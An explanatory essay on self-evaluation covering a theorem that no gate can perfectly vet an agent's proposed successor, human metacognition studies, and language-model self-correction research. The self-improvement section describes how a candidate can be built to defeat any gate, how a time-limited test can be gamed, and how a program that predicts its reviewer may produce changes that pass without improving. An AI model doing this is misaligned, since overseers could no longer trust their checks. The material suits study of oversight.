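Engineers can test an agent's proposed successor instead of asking the agent to trust it in advance. The test examines the current program and the proposed replacement, then accepts or rejects the change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls such a test a gate and proves that no gate can be perfect.

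They measure quality with a simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. A change is an improvement if it raises the score. The gate must always either accept or reject each change, and it should accept every improvement and nothing else.

Suppose a program V does all this. Let p be a program that prints 0 and stops, so p scores 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a program q that has access to its own text and does the following.

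1. It runs V to find out whether V would accept a change from p to q.
2. It prints 0 if V would accept the change, and 1 if V would reject it.

If V accepts q, q scores 0, so V has accepted a change that is no improvement. If V rejects q, q scores 1, so V has rejected an improvement. This is the same construction as the contrary program C, with a verdict in place of a prediction. The argument works for any measure of quality that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs score higher than others.

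Moser and colleagues show that a searcher cannot reliably find one improvement in a list, let alone judge every candidate correctly, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Their example is a generator that proposes a candidate q and then the original program p forever. This q prints 0 if the searcher selects it, and 1 otherwise. If the searcher selects q, it has chosen a program no better than p. If it doesn't, q is an improvement that the searcher has missed.

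Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate tosses coins but always stops and is wrong at most a third of the time on every pair of programs, a deterministic program can simulate every sequence of tosses and take the more probable verdict. That would give a gate that is never wrong, which can't exist. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder for an opponent to write, but it doesn't make the gate right about q. The limit applies whether the gate is a routine within the program or a separate monitor.

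Moser and colleagues exempt gates that consult people because, they argue, such a gate isn't a computable procedure. But if a person's judgements follow some program and she always reaches a verdict, the theorem covers her too. In practice, though, the contrary candidate would have to contain a working model of her, which nobody knows how to write.

Moser and colleagues say that their proof methods are classical and that the result about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They claim credit for the model of self-improvement, which covers searching as well as judging. The proof about gates also shows how to write a candidate that defeats any given test. A real program doesn't need the recursion theorem to do something similar. If it can predict its reviewer, it may learn to produce changes that the reviewer will accept, whether or not they are improvements.

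### What a limited test can guarantee

The impossibility disappears if the measure of quality has a time limit. Suppose a program now scores 1 only if it prints 1 within 1,000 steps, and the generator has a fixed time to produce each of at most 50 candidates. The gate can run every candidate for 1,000 steps and choose one that scores higher than the current program, if there is one.

The contrary candidate fails because it has to run the gate before it prints anything. The gate's procedure takes more than 1,000 steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

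However, the gate guarantees a higher score only within the limit. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of programs in which this score rises with every change while performance without the limit gets worse. Here is their construction for ten tasks.

| Version | Correct within the limit (measured score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Correct in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
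| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each new version speeds up one correct answer and gets another task wrong. The gate accepts all five changes because it treats a slow correct answer the same as a wrong one. No program in the sequence refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate.

If the owner needs answers within the limit, version 5 is the best of the six and nothing has gone wrong. The example is a warning for cases where the limit exists only to shorten testing. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would show that version 0 solves ten tasks and version 1 only nine. But someone who knew the longer limit could build the same kind of sequence with slower answers. Moser and colleagues do not establish how quickly such losses can grow when the source of the changes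 adapts to the testing schedule.

### Approving changes in practice

Engineers can often avoid these obstacles by restricting what a change may affect, for instance by letting the chess program edit only its table of piece values. The proof that the program never makes an illegal move then doesn't depend on how well a successor reasons, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle, and no gate has to predict what an edited version will do. But with this restriction, the program can't improve its move generator.

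Such a proof is unlikely to show that a new table wins more games. The engineer has to test for that, and because the test has limits, must choose which mistakes to risk. A gate can avoid every bad change by rejecting all changes, or keep every good one by accepting them all. Between these extremes, it can require a proof with each change, as the Gödel machine does. If its proof system is sound, the gate accepts only real improvements, but it misses infinitely many others.

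A change counts as an improvement only if the old program scores 0. If the old program never stops, running it can never show that it scores 0. This is why no machine can list all the real improvements, though a machine can list everything that a given proof system certifies. Demanding proofs makes sense for a program that controls pressure valves, but it seems excessive for a spelling program, whose owner can undo a bad change.

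The engineer can also hide the gate from the program that proposes changes. But every verdict gives the program some information about the gate, and after enough verdicts it may be able to predict them.

The results about gates all concern the worst case. Any fully general gate will fail on some candidate, but we need experiments to find out how often a real program will propose such a candidate and whether its ordinary corrections are any good. Tiling theorems take the agent's original goal as given. If the engineers set the pressure limit too high, a controller that tiles perfectly will pass that limit on to every successor.

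## Do brains check themselves with a separate mechanism?

Psychologists and neuroscientists study how people and animals react to their own mistakes, how confident they are in their answers, and how brain damage affects that confidence. They rely on this indirect evidence because they can't read a brain the way an engineer can read a program's code to see whether a separate routine checks its output. Most of their experiments concern quick judgements, such as which of two circles contains more dots. Lucas claims that a mind needs no extra part to criticise itself, and these experiments test that claim only for simple self-criticism, not for the kind that led logicians to replace naive set theory.

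### Measuring self-evaluation

In a typical experiment, a person makes a few hundred such judgements and rates her confidence after each one, without learning whether she was right. Her bias is her general tendency to give high or low ratings. Her metacognitive sensitivity is how well the ratings separate her right answers from her wrong ones. Someone who reports complete confidence every time has a strong bias and no sensitivity.

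Poor sensitivity doesn't always mean poor self-knowledge. Suppose a person's eyesight is so bad that she guesses almost every answer. Her right answers are mostly luck and feel the same as the wrong ones, so her ratings can't separate them even if she judges her evidence perfectly. If a brain injury worsened both her eyesight and her ratings, we couldn't tell from the ratings alone whether it had also damaged her ability to evaluate herself.

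Researchers deal with this by expressing both abilities in the same units. The measure d′ ("d prime") describes how well someone tells two kinds of stimulus apart. It is the distance between the average internal signals that the stimuli produce, divided by the spread of the noise. Meta-d′ describes how informative the person's confidence ratings are. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to give equally informative ratings if it used a single signal for both choices and ratings. If a person's d′ is 2 and her meta-d′ is 1, she evaluates her answers only as well as an ideal observer with half her ability to tell the stimuli apart.

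If meta-d′ is higher than d′, her ratings may draw on information that her choices didn't use. Fleming and Daw (2017) report in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* that such results are common, although other researchers have attributed them to estimation errors.

These measures require questions with right answers. For choices based on preference, such as between two snacks, *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* (2025) instead treats confidence as the person's estimate of how likely she would be to make the same choice again.

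### Three models of confidence

Fleming and Daw compare three models of where confidence comes from. Suppose a person has to say whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. Her internal signal averages +1 when the dots move right and −1 when they move left, with a standard deviation of 1 due to noise. She answers "right" if the signal is positive and "left" if negative, so she is correct 84 per cent of the time. On one trial the dots move right, but noise makes the signal −0.3, so she wrongly answers "left".

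In the first-order model, a person's confidence depends on the same signal as their choice. In the postdecisional model, they receive more evidence after choosing and combine it with the first signal. In the second-order model, a partly separate process has its own signal but has no direct access to the signal behind the choice. It infers how good the choice was from its own signal, the answer the person gave, and how reliable their answers usually are.

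The table shows her confidence in "left" if the later or separate signal is +1.0 and its noise is independent of the first signal's.

| Model | Evidence used | Resulting odds | Confidence in "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | The first signal | 1.8 to 1 for left | 65% |
| Postdecisional | The first signal and the later one | 4.1 to 1 for right | 20% |
| Second-order | The separate signal and the fact that she answered "left" | 1.4 to 1 for right | 42% |

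In the first-order model, her confidence can never fall below 50 per cent, because any signal that favoured "right" would have made her answer "right". She can be unsure, but she can't conclude that she has made a mistake. The other two models allow her to detect the error. She is less certain of the error in the second-order model because the separate process has no information that the first signal was weak, only that she answered "left" and that her answers are usually correct, which counts in favour of "left".

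Fleming and Daw point out that the second-order calculation is the same one a person would use to judge someone else's answer. This is close to Carruthers's view that we interpret ourselves the way we interpret other people.

The second process detects fewer errors if its noise is more like the noise in the first signal. If the two signals are identical, it detects none, and the second-order model becomes the first-order one. So a monitor needs different evidence from the process it monitors to find such mistakes, but this evidence doesn't have to come from a different part of the brain. Fleming and Daw leave open whether the second signal comes from a parallel pathway, from the same neurons at a later time, or from a noisy copy of the first signal.

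The three models are hard to tell apart because they all predict that as the stimulus gets clearer, people become more confident in their right answers and less confident in their wrong ones. Even the first-order model predicts this, because a mistake about a clear stimulus requires unusually strong noise, which usually pushes the signal only just past zero, where confidence is low.

### Noticing mistakes and changing one's mind

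In 1966 the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt reported that people doing fast choice tasks often corrected their own errors without being told of them. The simplest first-order model can't explain this. Later researchers found an electrical signal, the error-related negativity, at the scalp around the time of a wrong response. Fleming and Daw cite a study by Annika Boldt and Nick Yeung in which brain signals associated with error detection also predicted how confident people were in their correct choices. This suggests that noticing an error and feeling slightly unsure involve the same mechanism.

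A separate process could correct a wrong choice, but so could the process that made the choice, if it continues afterwards. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, describe a 2009 experiment by Arbora Resulaj and colleagues. Participants watched moving dots and pushed a handle towards a target about 20 centimetres away on the left or right. Sometimes they started towards one target and then veered towards the other, and they switched from wrong to right more often than the reverse.

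The dots vanished as soon as the handle moved, so nothing the participants saw afterwards could have changed their minds. Resulaj and colleagues attributed the changes to evidence the brain was still processing when the movement began. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* (2014) estimates that the last 300 to 400 milliseconds of evidence arrive too late to affect the first choice. If the brain continues to add up evidence after the hand starts moving, it can use this late evidence to reverse the choice without needing a second component to inspect the first decision.

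These reversals can improve performance considerably. In *An initial ‘snapshot’ of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed* (2022), participants changed their minds on 24 per cent of trials. They corrected an error on 18.5 per cent of all trials and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 5.4 per cent, which raised their accuracy from 67 to 80 per cent.

More recent work also supports continued accumulation. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (2025), patients changed their minds on about 10 per cent of trials, although they were under no time pressure and could still see the stimulus. A model in which evidence continued to accumulate after the first choice could predict when these changes would happen.

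Continued accumulation of evidence may not explain every correction. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (2020), Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues found that people changed their minds without additional evidence, mostly after slow initial responses. They suggested that a distinct mechanism was responsible. Fleming and Daw note that people detect some errors so quickly that the brain may have been collecting evidence against the choice in parallel.

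The second-order model also makes its own prediction that giving an answer should affect a person's confidence, because the answer is evidence about her first signal. In an experiment by Marta Siedlecka and colleagues, participants had to decide whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. One group rated their confidence after deciding, and another rated it after seeing the word but before deciding. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better in the group that decided first, as the model predicts. But this group may have had longer to think about the word before rating their confidence, so the postdecisional model could explain the result too.

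An experiment by Fleming and others avoids this problem. They used magnetic pulses to stimulate the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Pulses that conflicted with the movement a participant had made lowered her confidence in correct answers, and pulses that matched the movement raised her confidence, but neither changed her accuracy. The pulses gave her no new evidence about the stimulus, so this result fits the idea that people use information about their own actions to judge their answers.

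### Damage that affects confidence but not accuracy

If a separate mechanism supports self-evaluation, damage to it might make confidence less informative without making choices less accurate. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) tested this in patients who had had brain surgery for tumours or epilepsy. Seven had damage that included the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain, and 11 had damage to the temporal lobe, at the side. Another 19 participants had no brain damage.

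For each of 200 pairs of circles, participants chose the one with more dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The computer continually adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about equally often. In a memory task, participants studied lists of 50 words, then picked the word they had seen from each of 200 pairs and rated their confidence again.

| Group | Right answers about dots | Average confidence about dots | Meta-d′ ÷ d′ for dots | Meta-d′ ÷ d′ for words |
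|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal damage | 65.9% | 3.91 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage | 65.6% | 3.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| No damage | 64.6% | 4.15 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The patients with anterior prefrontal damage did as well as the others on the dot task and were about as confident on average, but their confidence was much less closely related to whether they were right. They still evaluated their memory normally. Fleming and colleagues conclude that the brain doesn't use one general mechanism for all self-evaluation.

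The evidence is limited, since there were only seven of these patients and their damage extended beyond the anterior prefrontal cortex. The difference between them and the temporal lobe patients was also borderline, with a p-value of 0.059 on one test and 0.044 on another. The study also found no patients with the opposite pattern, who misjudged their memory but not their perception. One mechanism may therefore still serve both tasks, with evaluating the dots requiring more of it.

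It is also unclear what the damage disrupted. The patients may have lost part of a system that represents confidence. Fleming and colleagues suggest that the anterior prefrontal cortex may instead help people keep a stable standard for their confidence ratings. Someone whose standard drifts might give the same evidence a 3 in one trial and a 5 in another, even if she could still judge the strength of the evidence normally.

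Animals can't describe their confidence in an answer, but they can show it by how long they wait for a reward. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, trained ten rats to smell a mixture of two odours and go to one of two ports, depending on which odour was stronger. After a correct choice, water arrived at a random time between half a second and eight seconds later. After an error, no water came, and the rat eventually left to start a new trial. The researchers also withheld water on 10 to 15 per cent of correct trials to measure how long a rat would wait when it was right.

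A rat that wants as much water as possible should leave when it can expect more from starting again than from waiting. Lak and colleagues derive a formula for when to leave. If starting again would bring one reward every 15 seconds on average, a rat that is 90 per cent confident should wait about 6.6 seconds, and one that is 60 per cent confident about 3.9 seconds. The rats' behaviour fitted the model well. When the odours were easier to tell apart, the rats waited longer after right choices and left sooner after wrong ones.

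Lak and colleagues temporarily inactivated the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region above the eyes. The rats' waiting times no longer tracked confidence properly, but their choices were as accurate as before. The researchers conclude that confidence judgements depend on a region that perceptual decisions don't need. However, the rats may still have had a normal sense of confidence and been unable to turn it into a sensible waiting time.

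This experiment also shows why a separate brain region doesn't imply separate evidence. In the model that Lak and colleagues fitted to the rats' behaviour, confidence and choice depend on the same internal signal, as in the first-order model. The orbitofrontal cortex could use that signal to control waiting without any independent information.

Experiments on other animals point to different regions. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, found that macaques need the upper dorsolateral part of the prefrontal cortex to judge their own memory, but not the orbitofrontal cortex. Some evidence also suggests that decisions and confidence don't depend on separate regions. Lak and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys in which neurons in the parietal cortex, further back in the brain, represented both a decision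 and the monkey's confidence in it.

### The dispute over magnetic stimulation

Patients have damage in different places, and their brains may have reorganised by the time researchers test them. Stimulation can avoid these problems because its effect is temporary and researchers can compare the same person with and without it. In 2010 Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues applied bursts of magnetic pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe. They reported that this made participants worse at evaluating their visual judgements, while the design of the task kept the accuracy of those judgements constant.

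Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) tried to replicate this effect twice in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, first by comparing different groups of people and then by comparing the same people under different conditions. Neither experiment showed that stimulation impaired self-evaluation. Some of the original researchers criticised the replication, and the replicating laboratory defended it in *Response to Ruby et al* (2018). That paper describes the 2010 finding as strong evidence for the role of the prefrontal cortex "if it stands up".

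Later studies haven't settled the matter. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants judged the orientation or emotion of faces shown for about 17 milliseconds. The researchers stimulated each participant's lateral prefrontal cortex and, for comparison, a region that processes touch. They concluded that the lateral prefrontal cortex does contribute to self-evaluation. Martin, Lane and Hsu still called the evidence from stimulation inconsistent in *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness* (2022) and proposed new experiments.

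Stimulation can also change bias without changing sensitivity. In *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation* (2026), 44 people received stimulation to the right parietal cortex and 44 received a sham version. The real stimulation reduced the effect of prior expectations on confidence but did not change how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A region can therefore influence confidence without determining how well it tracks accuracy.

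### Does noisy confidence need a second system?

People's confidence ratings usually contain less information than their choices, as if something had added noise after the choice. Some researchers have taken this as evidence of a separate metacognitive system. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, suspected that ratings are noisier only because they require a finer judgement. A person choosing between left and right only has to know which side the evidence favours, but to report high confidence, she must also judge whether the evidence is strong enough.

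They tested this on 319 people, who saw two squares for 300 milliseconds and had to say which contained more dots. In one condition, participants also reported whether they were at least 75 per cent likely to be correct. In others, they gave no ratings but learned, before or after seeing the squares, that one side was three times as likely to be correct or would earn three times as many points. If that side was the left, participants should answer "right" only if the dots alone made "right" at least 75 per cent likely. They therefore had to judge the strength of their evidence as finely as someone reporting high confidence, but without evaluating an answer they had already given.

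Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference in noise between any two conditions. This weakens the argument that noise is evidence of a separate system, since ordinary choices seem to be just as noisy when they require an equally fine judgement. But it doesn't show that there is only one system. As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, two mechanisms can be equally noisy for different reasons. Each participant also completed too few trials for precise individual estimates, and the comparisons between confidence and the other conditions included only 68 to 89 people each because the researchers couldn't obtain usable estimates for everyone.

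Other recent work makes the contrast between one mechanism and two less clear. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* (2025) criticises models that use different rules for choices and confidence, because a confidence rule that counts only evidence for the chosen answer can't easily explain the influence of evidence against it. *Gender and anxiety reveal distinct computational sources of underconfidence* (2026) uses a model in which evidence accumulates at different rates before and after the choice. We could describe this as one mechanism that changes speed or as two mechanisms that share a running total.

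### Separate parts in one person

The findings support some separation between performing and evaluating. People's confidence can draw on evidence that didn't inform their choices, and brain damage can affect performance and evaluation to different degrees. But the findings don't point to a single monitor. Patients who misjudged their perception could still evaluate their memory, and *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) suggests that judging a past performance and predicting a future one depend on different prefrontal areas. Some corrections may happen without a monitor, because the decision process continues after the first response.

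If Lucas meant that self-criticism uses no specialised machinery in the brain, the lesion studies count against him. But he regarded talk of parts of the mind as a metaphor, so he could reply that a person doubts her own answer whichever brain regions are involved. She also sees with her visual cortex, and nobody concludes that there are two observers. This reply is reasonable, but it applies equally to a program with a built-in monitor. Lucas would need another reason to count the program and its monitor as two systems while counting a person and her prefrontal cortex as one.

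We can't get that reason from the experiments, because their results would be the same whether we counted the person as one system or several. In each experiment, the researchers decided in advance to attribute both the answer and the rating to one participant. A participant also doesn't gain a new part when she notices a mistake, because whatever mechanism she uses to notice it was already in her brain when she made the mistake.

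## Can one language model be both author and critic?

A language model is a large network with fixed numerical settings, called weights. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and bases each token on all the text so far. If a user replies "Check your answer and correct any mistakes", the same weights process a longer text. Researchers control everything the model receives, so they know exactly what changes between its answer and its review of that answer. With people, they have to infer what happens between an answer and the doubts that follow.

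In intrinsic self-correction, a model critiques and revises its own answer without tools, reference answers or outside feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, call it a "more direct test" of whether models can improve their own answers than experiments in which a search engine or another model helps. The critic has the same weights as the author, and only text is added. A user or ordinary program code may ask the model to check its answer, but the request doesn't have to judge that answer, so the same sentence could follow every answer the model gives.

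The spelling program also applied the same rules twice, and it couldn't repair "sceince" because the word broke neither rule. A language model might do better because it can follow an instruction to check a solution, and checking a solution is sometimes easier than finding one. It also does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so a second pass lets it do more. If that is all the second pass contributes, a longer first answer might have worked just as well.

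### The arithmetic of a second pass

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. It then reviews its answers, flags the ones that look wrong, and rewrites only those. Among the flagged answers, rewriting makes half of the right ones wrong and corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones.

| What the critic flags | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
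| 20% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones | 70 | 48 | 678 |
| 20% of right answers, 80% of wrong ones | 70 | 96 | 726 |
| No right answers, all wrong ones | 0 | 120 | 820 |

The first critic lowers accuracy from 70 to 67.8 per cent, the second raises it to 72.6 per cent, and the third would need an answer key.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general formula. If A is the share of first answers that are right, H the share of right answers that revision spoils, and R the share of wrong answers that it repairs, then

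change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H.

A second pass therefore helps only if A is below R / (R + H). For the first critic, H is 10 per cent and R is 16 per cent, so the limit is about 62 per cent. This critic would raise a model's accuracy from 50 to 53 per cent, but it would lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 70 per cent.

Two of Zhang's results show how much the effect of self-correction depends on a model's initial accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, began with 17 per cent of its answers right on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The larger Llama-3.1-70B began with 89 per cent right on yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each model then corrected 35 per cent of its wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, and the larger only 5.4 per cent. The smaller model still gained 25.5 percentage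 points because it had few right answers to lose, while the larger, which had many, lost 1.1 points.

### What models can correct unaided

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside feedback. According to Stav and colleagues, critics also pointed out that some earlier successes had depended on information about which answers were right, as in the last row of the table. In 2024 Gladys Tyen and colleagues found that models were poor at finding mistakes in reasoning but could correct them once told where the mistakes were.

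Later results are better, though uneven. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven correction methods on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming, using about 100 questions from each of seven collections. In Self-Refine, an intrinsic method, the model alternates between criticising and rewriting its answer. Averaged over several models, this raised scores from 18.6 to 40.7 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 86.5 to 91.7 per cent on GSM8K. But Reflexion, in which the model writes notes on its earlier attempts, lowered the GSM8K average to 67.6 per cent when used without tools.

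The gain on GPQA may be partly an artefact. GPQA questions usually have four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. A starting average below that suggests that something other than ignorance, perhaps the format of the first answers, lowered the scores. The gain on GSM8K may simply come from writing out the reasoning. When Tie and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, the average rose to 92.0 per cent without a second pass.

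Tie and colleagues also tested Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions that check its own draft. On three hard sets of questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to correct 40.8 per cent of its wrong answers, but changed 7.5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, a second pass raises accuracy only if fewer than about 84 per cent of the first answers are right. DeepSeek-V3 gained little from extra correction. Tie and colleagues suggest that its training had already taught it to check its reasoning before answering.

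Stav and colleagues found that the type of task makes a large difference. They tested five models on logic puzzles, reasoning problems, expert-level questions and word games. In the logic puzzles, the model had to choose "true" or "false" for each letter so that every condition in a list held. Suppose the conditions are "A or B", "not A, or C", and "not B, or not C". If the model makes all three letters true, it can go through the list, see that the third condition fails, and make B false. Checking a solution this way is straightforward even for a long list, where finding one can be very hard.

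On these puzzles, a second pass raised Mistral Large's score from 34.6 to 65.0 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent. No model changed more than 2.1 per cent of all its answers from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues also had two other language models rate each task in a collection of reasoning problems by how easily someone could check an answer. Revision tended to help more on tasks rated easier to check (rank correlation 0.65). It did little good, or some harm, on tasks such as recommending a film.

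On the expert-level questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 11.0 to 13.5 per cent, even though it changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score rose only because it had so many wrong answers to change. A model that guessed again could produce much the same pattern. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, the same model replaced its clue in about 99 per cent of turns and scored worse than before.

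Zhang's study covers a larger set of 29 models with publicly available weights. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Zhang also gave 11 models five instructions for reviewing the same first answers to the yes-or-no questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and pressing the model to change its answer introduced more errors than it corrected.

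Some of Zhang's large gains need the same caution as the GPQA result. Llama-3.1-8B got only 17 per cent of the GSM8K problems right at first, but Tie and colleagues measured the same model at 82 per cent on a sample of them. Something in Zhang's first pass, such as the prompt or a length limit, probably lowered the score, and the second pass may mostly have made up for it. An unchanged score can be just as misleading. OLMo-3-7B solved the same 533 problems before and after revision because it either endorsed its answer or gave no clear verdict, and Zhang's procedure counted an unclear verdict as a decision to keep the answer.

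Repeating the review doesn't reliably improve the answers further. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) let six models revise their answers up to five times. When the models wrote their answers freely, accuracy rose in the first round or two and then levelled off or fell, as later revisions replaced right answers with wrong ones. When they chose from a list of options, they seldom changed their answers, whether right or wrong.

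Huang's finding therefore no longer holds as a general rule, but asking a model to check its answer is still risky when it has no clear way to test that answer. Zhang didn't include the strongest commercial models, but Stav and colleagues included Gemini 3 Pro, which rose from 97 to 100 per cent on the logic puzzles and from 80.9 to 82.3 per cent on the open-ended reasoning problems. Its gains were small partly because its first answers had few mistakes to correct.

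### Training the critic

All these experiments used models without further training. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training could improve the critic while keeping author and critic in the same model. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely.

One copy of each model earned rewards for solving mathematics problems. Another earned rewards only for correctly labelling its own solutions as right or wrong. A simple program determined the correct labels by comparing the solutions with an answer key. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that labelled every solution right would earn only half the possible reward.

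Training the models to check their own solutions also made them better at solving problems, but training them to solve problems did little for their ability to check. For the largest model, which had 7 billion weights, average accuracy on six sets of problems was 38.4 per cent after training to check and 38.9 per cent after training to solve. The model trained to check used about a quarter as much text. Chen and colleagues think this is because it checked solutions when they needed checking and avoided expressing doubt without purpose. In a separate test, they gave the 7-billion-weight models partly completed reasoning containing planted mistakes, and the one trained to check recovered more often.

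They also tested whether the skill carries over to solutions written by a different model. The table shows how often each model judged those solutions correctly.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion weights | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion weights | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

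The skill does carry over, which suggests that the models learned to assess mathematics rather than consult a private record of how they had reached their answers. This resembles Carruthers's view that we understand ourselves with the faculty we use on other people. But for the largest model, training to solve problems helped almost as much as training to check answers. The claim that learning to answer doesn't teach a model to judge answers may therefore hold only for small models. Chen and colleagues tested no larger models and no subjects other than mathematics.

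The trained model doesn't need the answer key when it checks a new solution, so its self-correction is still intrinsic. However, it learned how to check by training on outside verdicts. Without an answer key or something equivalent, the training program could not have distinguished good criticism from bad.

### Signals inside the network

A model may hold information about its mistakes that never appears in what it writes. As it processes a text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program, to predict from these numbers whether the model's reasoning is correct. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier probes by a different Zhang and colleagues, trained on reasoning steps that commercial models had labelled right or wrong. Those probes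 showed that hidden states carry information about correctness. They couldn't show that the model itself uses this information, because a probe works separately from the model.

Phan and colleagues looked for signs that models use it. They studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before giving a final answer. They planted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of the reasoning and let the model continue. In three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, the mistake usually spread through the reasoning to a wrong conclusion. Yet in 55 to 78 per cent of the GSM8K problems, the model gave the right final answer without mentioning an error. It corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6 per cent. A fourth model, Qwen3-4B, was much more likely to correct itself openly.

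To test whether the models were ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem again from scratch, Phan and colleagues hid the original question, leaving only the faulty reasoning. The silent corrections still occurred. They also occurred on newly written problems that the models couldn't have memorised.

Models rarely corrected their own mistakes in this way. According to figures from Phan and colleagues, when the DeepSeek models reached a wrong conclusion on ordinary GSM8K problems, their final answer was right only about 7 to 11 per cent of the time. A likely explanation is that a planted mistake conflicts with the network's own calculations, because the network would not have made it. A natural mistake comes from the same weights that later assess it, so the assessment may not detect it. Similarly, in Fleming and Daw's second-order model of human confidence, a monitor detects fewer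 errors the more closely its noise resembles that of the process it monitors.

To find out what silent correction involves, Phan and colleagues ran the model twice on each of 1,000 problems, once with a planted mistake and once without, and compared its hidden states. The model gave the right final answer both times. They subtracted the average state without a mistake from the average state with one, and called the difference a "critique vector". The words this vector makes more likely include "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly".

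They then added the vector to a model's hidden states while it worked. On problems with planted mistakes, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77 to nearly 90 per cent, and subtracting the vector lowered it to just above 50, so the signal affects what the model does. On ordinary problems the gains were modest, and a stronger tendency to criticise sometimes led Qwen3-4B to reject correct reasoning. In the earlier arithmetic, the vector raises the share of wrong answers the critic flags, but it can also raise the share of right answers it flags.

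Cruder signals can also help decide whether to revise. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to decide from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, whether to keep it or ask for a revision. On the yes-or-no questions, always revising lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while revising only when the gate called for it raised the score to 86.0 per cent. But on a test of causal reasoning, always revising raised another model's score from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent, while using the gate left it at 56.1. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory, partly because it isn't clear from the records that every gate was tested on questions it hadn't seen in training. A gate is an extra component, even though it relies on signals the model already produces.

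### Different errors and different information

An outside checker may help because it makes different errors from the author, or because it has different information. Suppose a bookkeeper adds up a column of figures wrongly. A colleague who adds the same column may get it right, because she is unlikely to make the same slip. A bank statement could also reveal the error, even to the bookkeeper, because it contains information that wasn't in the column.

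*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) tested a separate checker on questions that require combining facts from several passages. Five models answered 3,000 questions, one reasoning step at a time. When each model checked its own steps, average accuracy fell from 76.7 to 75.2 per cent. When a separately trained verifier checked them and explained any fault it found, accuracy was 8.8 points higher than in the best of the other conditions. The researchers had filtered the questions to suit this kind of step-by-step checking.

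The verifier read the same passages as the models it checked, so it had no extra information about the question. Its advantage came from training on 11,500 examples, most of which contained a deliberate error with a diagnosis and advice on how to fix it. The researchers built the verifier from Qwen3-8B, which was also one of the five models that answered the questions. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answer, author and checker had started with the same weights and differed only because of the checker's later training.

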